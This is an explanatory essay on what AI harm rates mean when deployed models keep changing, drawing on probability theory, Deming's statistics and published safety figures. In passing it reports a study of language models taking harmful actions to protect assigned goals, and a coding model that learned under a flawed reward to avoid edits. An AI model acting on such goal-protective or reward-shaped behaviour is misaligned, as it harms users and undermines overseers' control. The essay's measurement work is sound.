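# Whether rates of harmful AI outputs mean anything when the system keeps changing

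## What a harm rate measures and what changes underneath it

The harm rate of an AI system is the share of cases in a stated population that meet a stated criterion for harm. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish such rates when they release a model, and outside evaluators compute them to compare models. A typical figure is the percentage of test prompts that produced forbidden content, or the number of such replies per 100,000 in ordinary use. A drug keeps the same composition after its side-effect rate is measured in a trial, but companies alter deployed language models every few weeks, and in some cases several times a day. The users, safety filters and tests change too. It is therefore unclear what a rate measured on one system implies for the system that replaces it.

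### The parts of a harm rate

A language model produces its replies partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one occasion and dangerous instructions on the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the risk of a single query accordingly, as the probability that a yes-or-no judge marks a randomly drawn reply to it as harmful. A harm rate averages such risks over many inputs. Write *v* for the version of the system, *D* for the distribution of inputs, and *s* for a criterion that equals 1 when reply *y* to input *x* is harmful and 0 when it is not. Then

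$$r(v, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim v(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(x, y)\,].$$

The harm rate is the average score we would get if we endlessly drew inputs at the frequencies in *D*, had the version reply to each one, and scored each reply 0 or 1.

A version is one fixed configuration of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), sampling settings, tools and filters. Changing any of these creates a new version, even if the product keeps its name.

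A model's harm rate can change more than a hundredfold depending on the prompts it receives. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports two rates of hateful replies from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The rate was 0.039% (39 per 100,000 replies) in ordinary ChatGPT traffic and 5.7% on a test built from prompts that had drawn bad replies before. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on deliberately hard tests like this one do not represent average traffic. Even the traffic figure covers only part of the model's use, since Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others.

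The criterion needs someone or something to apply it, and that judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the true criterion from the judge that stands in for it. If the judge catches a share TPR of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR} \cdot r + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - r).$$

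They give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts on one system and undercounts on the other. When harms are rare, false alarms dominate the measured rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.03% and the judge catches nine in ten harmful replies but flags one in a thousand harmless ones. The measured rate is then about 0.13%, and roughly four in five flags are false alarms. The criterion for harm may also be unclear. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians rating replies to people in distress agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

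A harm rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted. In the same post, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those figures describe what users write, not harmful replies, but a harm rate would differ between users and messages in the same way. The rate also depends on which cases are included in the denominator. In one setting of *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), 76.8% of the test runs ended in either a harmful action or a refusal. The harm rate is 59.0% among those runs and 45.3% if the unresolved runs are included.

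A harm rate also depends on how many replies testers sample for each request. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they took only the model's most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful one. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% drew at least one harmful reply. The second figure can be high even when almost all replies are safe.

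### Sampling error and the meaning of zero

Evaluators do not observe *r* directly. They estimate this target quantity by counting *k* harmful replies among *n* and reporting *k/n*. If the cases are independent draws from *D*, the typical error of that estimate is about the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*.

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A developer samples 100,000 replies from Version 1 of a chatbot and finds 30 harmful ones. The measured rate is 0.03%, with a 95% interval from about 0.020% to 0.043%. The developer then updates the model to Version 2, and none of its first 5,000 replies is harmful.

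A run of 5,000 harmless replies is only weak evidence that the update was an improvement. If the true rate of harmful replies is *r*, the chance of *n* harmless replies in a row is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For 5,000 replies the bound is 0.06%, twice the rate measured on Version 1. If Version 1's true rate were exactly 0.03% and the update changed nothing, all 5,000 replies would still be harmless about 22% of the time. The developer would need 10,000 harmless replies in a row to lower the bound to 0.03%, and 15,000 to lower it to 0.02%, the bottom of Version 1's interval. If the developer checks the tally every day and stops when the result is convenient, the stated 5% error rate no longer holds.

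Rarer harms require far larger samples. Angell and colleagues point out that a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, will produce about one harmful reply a day. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of one million would probably miss. Under the 3/*n* rule, bounding the failure rate at that level requires 30 million correctly judged conversations with no failures.

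These intervals account only for random sampling error, on the assumption that the system version, the input distribution and the judge stayed the same from the first case to the last.

### What changes while the count runs

One thing that changes is the model's weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, retrains its model Composer on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after running its test suites. In one of the paper's examples, training rewarded the model partly for its edits to code and never penalized it for edits it did not make. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of replies with edits fell until the company corrected the reward. During that period, the rate of harmful edits per reply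 could have fallen without any single edit becoming safer.

A developer can change the rest of the configuration without changing the weights, by rewriting the system prompt, connecting a new tool or tightening a filter. For example, by October 2025 OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones, which can change the product's harm rate.

Usage also changes over time. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, outside tools and the seasons among the causes. Attackers change it further by repeating and sharing whatever worked last time. The models that grade the replies change as well. OpenAI recomputed GPT-5's scores on its hard-prompt test because the graders had changed since the original report. In its post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones.

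Williams and colleagues report real examples of such changes across four successive releases. Their rates, given as harmful replies per 100,000 in sampled ChatGPT traffic, are of the same order of magnitude as those in the invented example.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
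| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The differences in the self-harm row may be due to chance. The GPT-5.2 column is based on about 200,000 conversations, so a rate of 5.0 represents roughly ten cases. The 95% interval around that rate runs from about 2.4 to 9.2, which includes every figure in the row. But the hate rate more than tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, an increase far too large to be explained by chance.

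The new model may well be responsible for a rise that large. But Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates week by week within a single release. For the median category, the rate varied more during one release than between releases. The change of release mattered more only among the categories whose rates moved most. They caution that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during each release confound the comparison. In the strict sense of "version", "GPT-5.1" therefore names several successive versions, and its published rate is an average over them.

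### How benchmarks report it

Published safety tests seldom show any of this. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a scoring rule, and found that 166 of them (79%) use a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only measure. The paper criticizes benchmark developers for treating these observed frequencies as calibrated probabilities of unsafe behavior, usually without a confidence interval or any allowance for a change in the inputs. It cites examples of this practice but does not count them, so the 79% covers only the use of pass-or-fail proportions.

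The charge is fair for the 89% of the benchmarks that use fixed, predefined data. A proportion measured on a fixed list of prompts describes only that list. Estimating the probability of harm in use also requires knowing how often similar prompts arrive, which the list does not show. Yu and colleagues recommend the plainer term "observed frequency", along with an exact record of the system prompt, the model settings and the version of the judge. That record would show readers which system was measured, but it would not help if that system is no longer in use.

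### The sceptical argument

From here a sceptic can argue that harm rates are of no use for deciding what to release:

1. A probability of harm needs a fixed population of cases.
2. Each update replaces the population.
3. Updates arrive before measurement of the current version is complete.

So a measured rate describes nothing that anyone will use next.

The first premise comes from the view that a probability is a frequency within some population, which other theories of probability reject. The formula above gives the premise some support, since *r* has no value until someone fixes *D*.

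The second premise does not distinguish the prompts a system receives from its replies. New weights can alter the reply to every prompt, so if a case is a prompt together with its reply, every case could be new. But the prompts may stay much the same after an update.

The third premise is stronger for rarer harms. Williams and colleagues drew their GPT-5.1 sample from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and their GPT-5.2 sample starts two days later. Those four weeks of ChatGPT traffic were more than enough to measure a harm that occurs 38 times in 100,000 replies. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) even in its five-hour cycle, so for common harms the difficulty is more likely to be judging the replies than gathering them. The premise is much stronger for a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, since few developers could judge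 30 million conversations before the next update.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion follows only if a rate that no longer describes the system in use also provides no evidence about it. Without evidence from Version 1's 100,000 replies, the developer in the invented example knows only that Version 2 probably fails less than 0.06% of the time. If those replies are evidence about Version 2, the developer knows more, but has to say how much more and why.

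## Whether a probability needs a fixed population

The sceptic's first premise is that a probability of harm needs a fixed population of cases. Anyone who uses statistics to assign a probability to a single case has to choose a population over which to take the rate, and every case belongs to many populations. Philosophers call such a population a reference class, and the problem of choosing one the reference class problem.

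### Which class a case belongs to

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn illustrated the problem with an invented Englishman, John Smith, who has consumption (tuberculosis) and is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. Both figures can be true and both apply to Smith, but they support opposite advice. Even together, they do not show what happens to consumptive Englishmen. If these are a small part of each group, nearly all of them could die in Madeira, or nearly all could recover, and both figures would still hold.

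Venn thought that an insurance office could use either table and be right in the long run, as long as the mix of customers stayed the same. But he saw that the mix would change once the consumptive Englishmen had read the tables. They would apply as consumptives to get the better terms, and the table for Englishmen would stop being accurate. Venn called forecasts that undo themselves in this way "suicidal prophecies". Measured harm rates can also undo themselves, because a developer who finds a high rate has a reason to retrain the model, after which the rate may no longer hold.

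The choice is easier when one class is part of another, as men with cancer are part of the class of all men. Venn advised narrowing the class until the loss of cases outweighs the gain in their similarity to the case at hand. Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher who named the problem, later reduced this advice to the rule of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

Reichenbach's rule suits life insurance, because thousands of people share an age and an occupation. It fails for a version that answers a single request before the developer replaces it. The narrowest class for that reply has one member, so its harm rate is either 0% or 100%. Under the rule, the developer must therefore use a wider class, such as replies from the product's earlier versions or all past replies to medical questions. Neither class contains the other, so the developer faces the same choice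 as Smith. Few real versions are replaced that quickly, but some of Cursor's serve for five hours, and the same problem arises for any harm too rare to count in that time.

### What each theory makes of a changing system

Suppose someone files a die a little after every throw, so that the chance of a six rises in equal steps from 1/6 on the first throw to 1/2 on the six-hundredth. This is the worst case of the update problem, because every throw uses a slightly different version of the die.

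Whether "the probability of a six" means anything here depends on what makes a probability statement true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) opens with this question.

**Actual frequencies.** On the simplest theory, a probability is the share of cases in some actual class that have the feature in question. If 200 of the 600 throws are sixes, the probability of a six among those throws is one third. The theory handles the filed die easily, because the share doesn't depend on how the throws came about. But it gives strange results for small classes. The probability of a six on the four-hundredth throw, taken alone, is 0 or 1. In the invented example, Version 2's harm probability over its first 5,000 replies is zero, even if the update changed nothing.

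Venn based probability on long series of cases, but he knew that these series change over time. Average life in England lasted perhaps forty years in his day and clearly less a century earlier. He concluded that a statistician can have too many figures as well as too few, since old figures describe different conditions. He argued that we can speak of a long run only if we suppose that present circumstances will continue, and so replace the changing series with an imaginary fixed one. For Venn, then, the fixed population was often a hypothesis we adopt to make our statements precise.

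**Limiting frequencies.** Richard von Mises, an Austrian-born mathematician, made a fixed series part of the definition of probability. He allowed probabilities only in what he called a collective, an endless sequence of trials such as throws of a die. In a collective, the share of sixes approaches a limit, and it approaches the same limit in any subsequence chosen without using the results of the selected throws.

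The throws of a filed die can fail either condition. Suppose the die is filed between throws so that every odd throw must give a six and no even throw can. The share of sixes approaches one half, but anyone who bets on a six only on the odd throws always wins, so the sequence is not a collective. In the original case, the filing is steady and there are only 600 throws, so there is no limit to approach. If the filing stopped there and the throws continued forever, the limit would be 1/2, whatever happened in the first 600.

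Von Mises therefore gives the sceptic's premise its strongest support. He also accepted the consequence for single cases, that one particular person's probability of death has no meaning. A developer who agrees with him can speak of a version's probability of harm only by imagining that the version keeps answering forever under unchanged conditions.

**Propensities.** Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability belongs to the set-up that produces an outcome, and measures how strongly the set-up tends to produce it. Each throw of the filed die then has its own propensity, 1/6 at the start and 1/2 at the end, even though each set-up occurs only once. The theory requires a set-up that someone could repeat.

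Language models meet this condition unusually well, because a set-up can still be repeated after an update takes it out of service. Anyone who keeps the weights and settings of the withdrawn version can run the same prompt through it thousands of times, much as Angell and colleagues did with each of their harmful requests.

*Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* argues that a propensity has no strict connection to the frequency that endless repetition would produce, because a fair die can produce any sequence of results, however often we throw it. A propensity therefore cannot be defined as a frequency, although an observed frequency is evidence about it.

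The propensity for harm also depends on what counts as the same set-up. Popper held that a "repeated" experiment is a new one under more or less similar conditions, and somebody has to decide which similarities matter. If the description of a language model's set-up includes the random seed (the number that starts off the computer's random draws), the reply is in principle fixed, and the propensity is 0 or 1. If the description leaves out the seed, the propensity can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If it also leaves out the prompt and gives only how often each prompt arrives, the propensity is an average over prompts.

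**Degrees of belief.** For a Bayesian, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which has to obey the rules of probability and to change with evidence in a set way. A Bayesian can give a probability to one throw of one die without mentioning any population. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained how frequencies can still guide such beliefs. He called a series of trials exchangeable, for a given person, if that person gives the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of sixes, whatever the order. De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of yes-or-no trials as exchangeable must assign probabilities of the form

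$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta),$$

where *k* is the number of sixes in *n* throws. In words, this person reasons as if every throw had the same unknown chance *θ* of a six, independently of the others, and *μ* describes what the person believed about *θ* before the first throw. The fixed rate comes out of a judgment that order does not matter. Someone who knows about the filing will not make that judgment, since the latest throws are a better guide to the next one than the earliest are.

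The developer's judgment about whether the update matters can change a prediction considerably. If all values of *θ* seem equally likely at the start, the probability that the next case is harmful, after *k* harmful cases in *n*, is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This starting assumption is unrealistic, because it treats a harm rate of 90% as no less likely than one near zero, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Using only Version 2's 5,000 replies, all harmless, the formula gives 1/5,002, or about 0.020%. If the developer regards the replies of both versions as one exchangeable series, with 30 harmful cases in 105,000, it gives 31/105,002, or about 0.030%, which is roughly one and a half times the first figure.

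### Whether any theory escapes the choice of class

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects every theory of probability that can guide action, not just the frequency theories that critics usually raise it against. The classical theory divides the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible ones, so its answer depends on how we split up the possibilities. Logical theories measure how strongly evidence supports a claim, and their answer depends on which evidence we include. Hájek's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023) add that the right class seems to be the one picked out by all the relevant evidence, but that we cannot tell which evidence is relevant without appealing to probabilities. Propensity theories have to specify which features define the set-up, as the random seed example showed.

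Some theories avoid the problem. The most permissive form of Bayesianism requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, so they don't have to match the frequency in any particular class. Hájek replied that such a theory gives no reason to prefer one consistent set of beliefs to another, and does not explain why anyone should rely on probabilities when deciding what to do. A Bayesian who adds that beliefs should follow known frequencies has to specify which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees with Hájek on this point and rejects the proposal that reading probabilities as beliefs instead of propensities solves the problem. It argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs.

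Hájek separated the question of what probabilities are from the question of which ones to use. His answer to the first was that a probability always has two arguments, the event and the condition under which we consider it, so "the probability of harm" with no condition is incomplete. The harm rate *r*(*v*, *D*) already has this form, since it names a version and an input distribution. So GPT-5.4's very different rates of hateful replies in ordinary traffic and on hard prompts do not contradict each other. But a developer with one decision to make still has to choose which conditional probability to act on, and Hájek left that question open.

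*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* offers a partial reply. It concedes that statistics cannot solve the problem for an individual case but argues that making many predictions at once eases it. Suppose, for example, that 0.2% of replies in Portuguese are harmful, but only 0.01% of replies about medication. For one Portuguese question about medication, the developer cannot tell which rate to trust. For 20,000 such questions, the first rate would mean 40 harmful replies and the second would mean 2, so a count will show that at least one of the rates is badly wrong. Venn likewise recommended drawing up a separate table for consumptive Englishmen in Madeira.

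This argument is persuasive for a version that answers millions of questions, but less so when a developer has to decide about a version before anyone has used it. The 20,000 replies must then come from earlier versions, and counting them can show which figure was right for those versions but not which is right for the new one.

### What the share of sixes estimates

Even so, the share of sixes on the filed die estimates something definite. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance of a six on throw *i*, and suppose for now that the throws are independent, so that the result of one throw does not affect the chance on any other. Let *K* be the number of sixes in *n* throws. The expected value of *K* is the sum of the individual chances, so the expected share *K/n* is their average, *p̄*.

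The likely error of that estimate is just as easy to find. The result of a single throw has variance *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), and the variances of independent throws add up, so

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{K}{n}\right)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)=\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)-s^2}{n},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2 .$$

The term *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n* is the variance for a die whose chance of a six is always *p̄*. *s*² measures how much the chances differ from one another, and it cannot be negative. So when the chances vary, the share of sixes is at least as steady as it would be if they were all equal. Siméon Denis Poisson studied trials with varying chances in 1837, in the work that gave the law of large numbers its name.

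For the filed die, *p̄* is 1/3 and *s*² is about 0.0093. The typical error of the share is 1.88 percentage points, compared with 1.92 for an unfiled die with a constant chance of 1/3. With the alternating die, the share after any even number of throws is exactly one half, with no sampling error, even though no throw had a chance of one half.

The upper bound for a run with no harmful cases also holds when the chance of harm varies from case to case. The chance that none of *n* independent cases is harmful is the product of the terms (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), which is never larger than (1 − *p̄*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Version 2's upper bound of about 0.06% would therefore hold for the average chance of harm across its 5,000 replies even if the developer had changed the system prompt after every reply.

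However, the smaller variance applies to a narrower target, the average *p̄* over the requests that happened to arrive. If the developer wants the rate over the whole input distribution *D*, random variation in which requests arrive adds another source of error. With independent draws from *D* and a single version, this adds back exactly the amount that *s*² removed, and the variance is again *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*.

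A defender of the premise can answer that the 600 throws are themselves a fixed population, and in a sense they are, because the list of past throws will not change. But every system that keeps records has such a list, however often its developer updates the system. The published rates for GPT-5.1 are averages over a list of this kind. If that is all the premise requires, updates cannot stop a system from meeting the requirement, and the sceptic's second premise does not support the sceptic's conclusion.

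Developers often update a system because of the harmful replies they have just seen, so its replies are not independent. This does little damage to the estimate. If someone files a die in response to each throw, the share of sixes still estimates the average chance of a six just before each throw, as long as the number of throws is set in advance.

Shared causes are more serious. When attackers pass around a prompt that works, many harmful replies arrive together, so 5,000 replies carry less information than 5,000 independent ones would. If *n* replies all have the same chance of harm, and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the measured rate is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent replies. With 5,000 replies, a correlation of 0.001 makes the variance about six times as large.

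### Describing a stock and predicting a process

A typical run of 600 throws of the filed die has 200 sixes, which gives a 95% interval of about 29.6% to 37.0%. This interval is good for the average chance of a six over those throws, but it is a bad guide to the next throw, because the chance was 1/2 on the last one.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming built his account of statistics on this difference. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) calls a study enumerative when people will act on the material they sampled. A buyer who tests samples from a shipload of ore to decide what the shipload is worth is doing an enumerative study. A study is analytic when people will act on the process that produced the material, to improve what it produces later. Trials of wheat varieties are analytic because the farmer wants to know about future harvests.

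Deming distinguished the two kinds of study by whether examining every unit would answer the question. It would do so completely in an enumerative study, apart from the limits of the measurement method, but not in an analytic study. *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference* (Deming, 1942) had drawn an earlier form of the distinction, between predictions about existing products and predictions about products that may not have been made yet, where the evidence comes from the same or similar processes.

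To apply the criterion to the invented example, suppose the developer correctly judged every reply Version 1 ever gave. The developer would then know how many were harmful, with no sampling error, but would still have to decide whether to release Version 2.

Deming complained that textbooks blur the difference. In one standard exercise he cited, someone burns ten chutes from one batch and nine from another, compares the burning times, and concludes that the two "populations" may be identical. Deming asked which populations these were. The tested chutes no longer existed, so only the two manufacturing processes could be of interest, and the textbook gave no information about how the test was run. Similarly, nobody will reuse the replies an AI system gives in a developer's tests, and they matter only as evidence about the system.

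Deming concluded from this that nobody can compute the risk of making a wrong decision in an analytic problem, because nobody can gather enough data to predict future conditions. Taken literally, this would support most of the sceptic's argument. But Deming also allowed that statisticians have "weak conditional formulas" for such problems, and one of his cases shows what the condition can be. Two years of tests on a railway found little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of iron-ore pellets per car. Statistical theory could not predict that this would continue, but the engineers and accountants were confident that it would for the next two years, so the result was useful to them.

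The more defensible claim is therefore that computing the risk requires an assumption about how the future resembles the past, and that the data alone do not supply it. A Bayesian can attach a degree of belief to the assumption and calculate a single overall risk, but that figure is no better than the belief. Deming advised making the assumption explicit. When an airline told him that nine aircraft would undergo 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions", he resolved to make his clients' experts specify in advance the ranges of stress that an experiment would cover, and to tell them that the results would hold only within those ranges.

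The record may already contain some of the relevant knowledge, but the usual summary discards it. Deming pointed out that an average and its standard error stay the same if we shuffle the observations, so they lose any information in the order. For the filed die, the share of sixes is one third in any order, yet a typical run has about 75 sixes in the first 300 throws and about 125 in the last 300. A chart of the results in sequence would show the rise.

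Walter Shewhart, the physicist who devised control charts for factories, started from the assumption that processes change. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, he remarked in 1944 that classical statistics assumes a "statistical universe" exists, while quality control assumes it does not.

Someone who knows that the filing goes on at a steady pace can fit a straight line to the 600 results to estimate the chance on the last throw. The estimate is correct on average, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points. That is roughly twice the error of the overall share, but the overall share estimates the average chance across all the throws rather than the chance on the last one. The line would be useless if the person with the file had then replaced the die. The 600 results would be the same either way, so we could not tell from them whether the die had been replaced.

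A prediction needs some link between past and future cases, but they need not come from a fixed population. De Finetti described such links in 1938 as partial exchangeability, using the example of several coins. If the coins look exactly alike, a person may treat all their tosses as one exchangeable series. If they look completely different, the tosses of one coin may carry no information about another. If they look similar but not identical, the order of each coin's tosses does not matter, and the person uses results from all the coins to predict each one, but gives more weight to that coin's own results.

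Successive versions of a language model are like coins that are similar but not identical. Within one version, a developer may have good reason to ignore the order of the replies. Replies from an older version are still some evidence about a newer one, and how much to discount them depends on how alike the versions are. Evidence that they are alike has to come from whatever the update didn't change, which often includes most of the prompts that users send.

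## Four populations a harm rate can refer to

A developer who announces that a chatbot's harm rate is 0.03% could be referring to any of four populations: the replies the chatbot has already given, one fixed version of it, the service people use, or the process that produces new versions. An update affects each population differently. In the invented example, the 30 harmful replies among 100,000 are strong evidence about Version 1's past output and about Version 1 itself. They are weaker evidence about the service once Version 2 handles some of the traffic, and almost no evidence about how often the developer's training process produces a bad version.

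### Replies already given

Let *N* be the number of replies a system gave in some past period, such as the month of March. The past-output rate is the share of them that were harmful:

$$r_{\text{past}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(x_i,y_i).$$

A regulator, an insurer or a court needs this rate to find out how much harm a system did. The formula contains no input distribution because the requests have already arrived. A later update to Version 2 cannot make the figure false, because it does not change what Version 1 produced in March. The figure changes only if someone corrects the records or revises the criterion for harm.

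This is an enumerative problem in Deming's sense, so a full count would answer it. The sampling error therefore falls to zero as the sample approaches the full set of replies. If testers judge a random sample of *n* of the *N* replies, the typical error is the usual √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) multiplied by about √(1 − *n*/*N*). If Version 1 gave 200,000 replies in March and the developer judged a random half of them, the error is about 29% smaller than the usual formula implies.

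Outsiders seldom have such records and rely on databases of reported incidents. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from volunteers, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, searches news articles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the counts are probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm because so many harms go unreported. That is plausible, although the AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harms and near misses. Even a correct lower bound cannot show that a system was safe, because the actual amount of harm could be higher.

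### One frozen version

The version rate is the *r*(*v*, *D*) from the first section. A developer needs it to decide whether a version is safe enough for a particular use. Here the developer chooses the input distribution, which could be last month's traffic, a set of hard prompts, or a guess about traffic in a country where the product is about to launch.

An update does not make this rate false either, but it can make the rate irrelevant. Testers can still rerun Version 1 after Version 2 replaces it, but once the developer deletes Version 1's weights, only the old records remain.

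Readers often cannot tell which version a rate belongs to. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model but kept the name GPT-5. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated graders scored the updated model as behaving as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5. The share of unwanted replies on this test fell from 73% to 8% under one product name. Each figure can be correct for its own version, but someone who quotes either as "GPT-5's rate" could be wrong by a factor of about nine.

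### The service as users meet it

Developers often run several versions at once, for example while they move users gradually to a new one. If version *v* handles a share *w<sub>v</sub>* of the requests, and *D<sub>v</sub>* is the distribution of the requests it receives, the service rate is

$$r_{\text{service}}=\sum_v w_v\,r(v,D_v).$$

The service rate is the chance that a request sent to the product today draws a harmful reply. Suppose Version 1 has a true harm rate of 0.03% and handles 70% of the traffic, while Version 2 has a true harm rate of 0.015% and handles the other 30%. The service rate is 0.7 × 0.03% + 0.3 × 0.015%, or 0.0255%. If the developer reverses the split, the service rate falls to 0.0195%, although neither version has changed.

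That calculation assumes both versions receive the same mix of requests, which is false when a service reroutes sensitive conversations, as ChatGPT does. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI chose reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking for some of these conversations and said GPT-5-thinking applied safety guidelines more consistently.

Routing of this kind can affect the service's harm rate far more than the traffic shares suggest. Suppose that 1% of requests are sensitive, that Version 1 gives harmful replies to 2% of them and Version 2 to 0.5%, and that both versions give harmful replies to about 0.01% of all other requests. On the full mix of traffic, the two versions then have the same overall rates as before, 0.03% and 0.015%. If a router sends every sensitive request to Version 2 and everything else to Version 1, the service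 rate is about 0.015%, as low as if Version 2 handled all the traffic, although it handles only 1%. Averaging the two overall rates with weights of 99% and 1% would give almost 0.03%, twice the true figure. The correct calculation uses each version's rate on the requests it receives.

### The process that makes new versions

Nobody can measure Version 3 before it exists. A developer can still ask how often the process that will produce it turns out a version with an unacceptable harm rate. If *P* is the process and *b* is the highest acceptable rate, the process failure rate is

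$$\beta=\Pr_{v\sim P}\big[\,r(v,D)>b\,\big].$$

Here each case is a whole version, so a version counts once however many replies it gives. An update adds one case, provided the developer has not changed the process. If Version 1 met the bar, the developer has one success in one attempt, and the 95% upper bound on *β* is 95%, because a process that fails 19 times in 20 would still produce one good version in 20. Judging another million of Version 1's replies would not lower that bound.

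*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) studies this population for fine-tuned models, which are general models trained further for a particular task. It defines a recipe as everything except chance that determines the result of a training run, including the starting model, the data, the training settings and the software. Two runs of one recipe still give different models, because the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters are random.

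Publishers of such models rarely tell readers how much the runs differ. Choi and colleagues examined the model cards, or documentation, of the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face and of 200 others drawn at random from the top 5,000. Only three of the 300 models had results from more than one run on their cards, and none had the share of runs that failed. In the random group, 56% of the cards gave the random seed, usually the software's default of 42. Two publishers disclosed that they had released the best of three runs, so anyone who repeats their training procedure once should expect a worse result on average.

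Choi and colleagues then combined nine starting models with four amounts of training data to get 36 recipes, and ran each one 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. The task was to detect whether an answer to a question contained invented information. A run failed if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on invented and on genuine answers, was below 70%. Guessing scores 50%. They set the highest tolerable failure rate at 10% of runs.

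Judging recipes by their mean score worked badly. Of the 27 recipes whose mean was above the bar, 15 failed in more than 10% of their runs. In one recipe, most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 scored below 70%, several of them close to guessing. The mean was 88%, which almost no run scored. More runs would have made this mean more precise without showing how often the recipe fails. The median has the same problem, since it can stay above the bar when 29 of 59 runs fail.

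The table gives the results for five of the approval rules that Choi and colleagues compared. The last rule uses an upper bound with 90% confidence.

| Approve the recipe if | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Of these, failed in over 10% of the 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mean score reaches the bar | 27 | 27 | 15 |
| the median score reaches the bar | 27 | 27 | 15 |
| the mean minus two standard deviations reaches the bar | 16 | 11 | 0 |
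| at most 10% of runs failed | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| the upper bound on the failure rate is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The third and fourth rules look safe after 59 runs, but both approve more recipes after five, when the evidence is weaker. A recipe that fails one time in five has a 33% chance of producing five good runs in a row. The upper-bound rule approves nothing until it has at least 22 runs. Choi and colleagues also applied each rule to 29 runs of a recipe and checked the decision against the other 30. When the mean rule approved a recipe, the failure rate in those 30 runs exceeded 10% in 48% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the upper-bound rule.

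Choi and colleagues therefore propose that publishers add a "recipe card" to the documentation. It would give the number of runs, including discarded ones, the number that failed, the resulting upper bound, and the people who chose the bar and the tolerable failure rate. The publisher has to fix the bar, the tolerable failure rate and the number of runs in advance, because otherwise it could choose them to fit the scores.

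The number 59 comes from the same argument as the 3/*n* rule for harmless replies, with training runs in place of replies. If a recipe fails 5% of the time, the chance of 59 good runs in a row is

$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.0485.$$

A recipe that fails more often is even less likely to pass every run. After 59 independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 4.95%. With 58 runs it would be slightly over 5%, and one failure among the 59 would raise it to about 7.8%.

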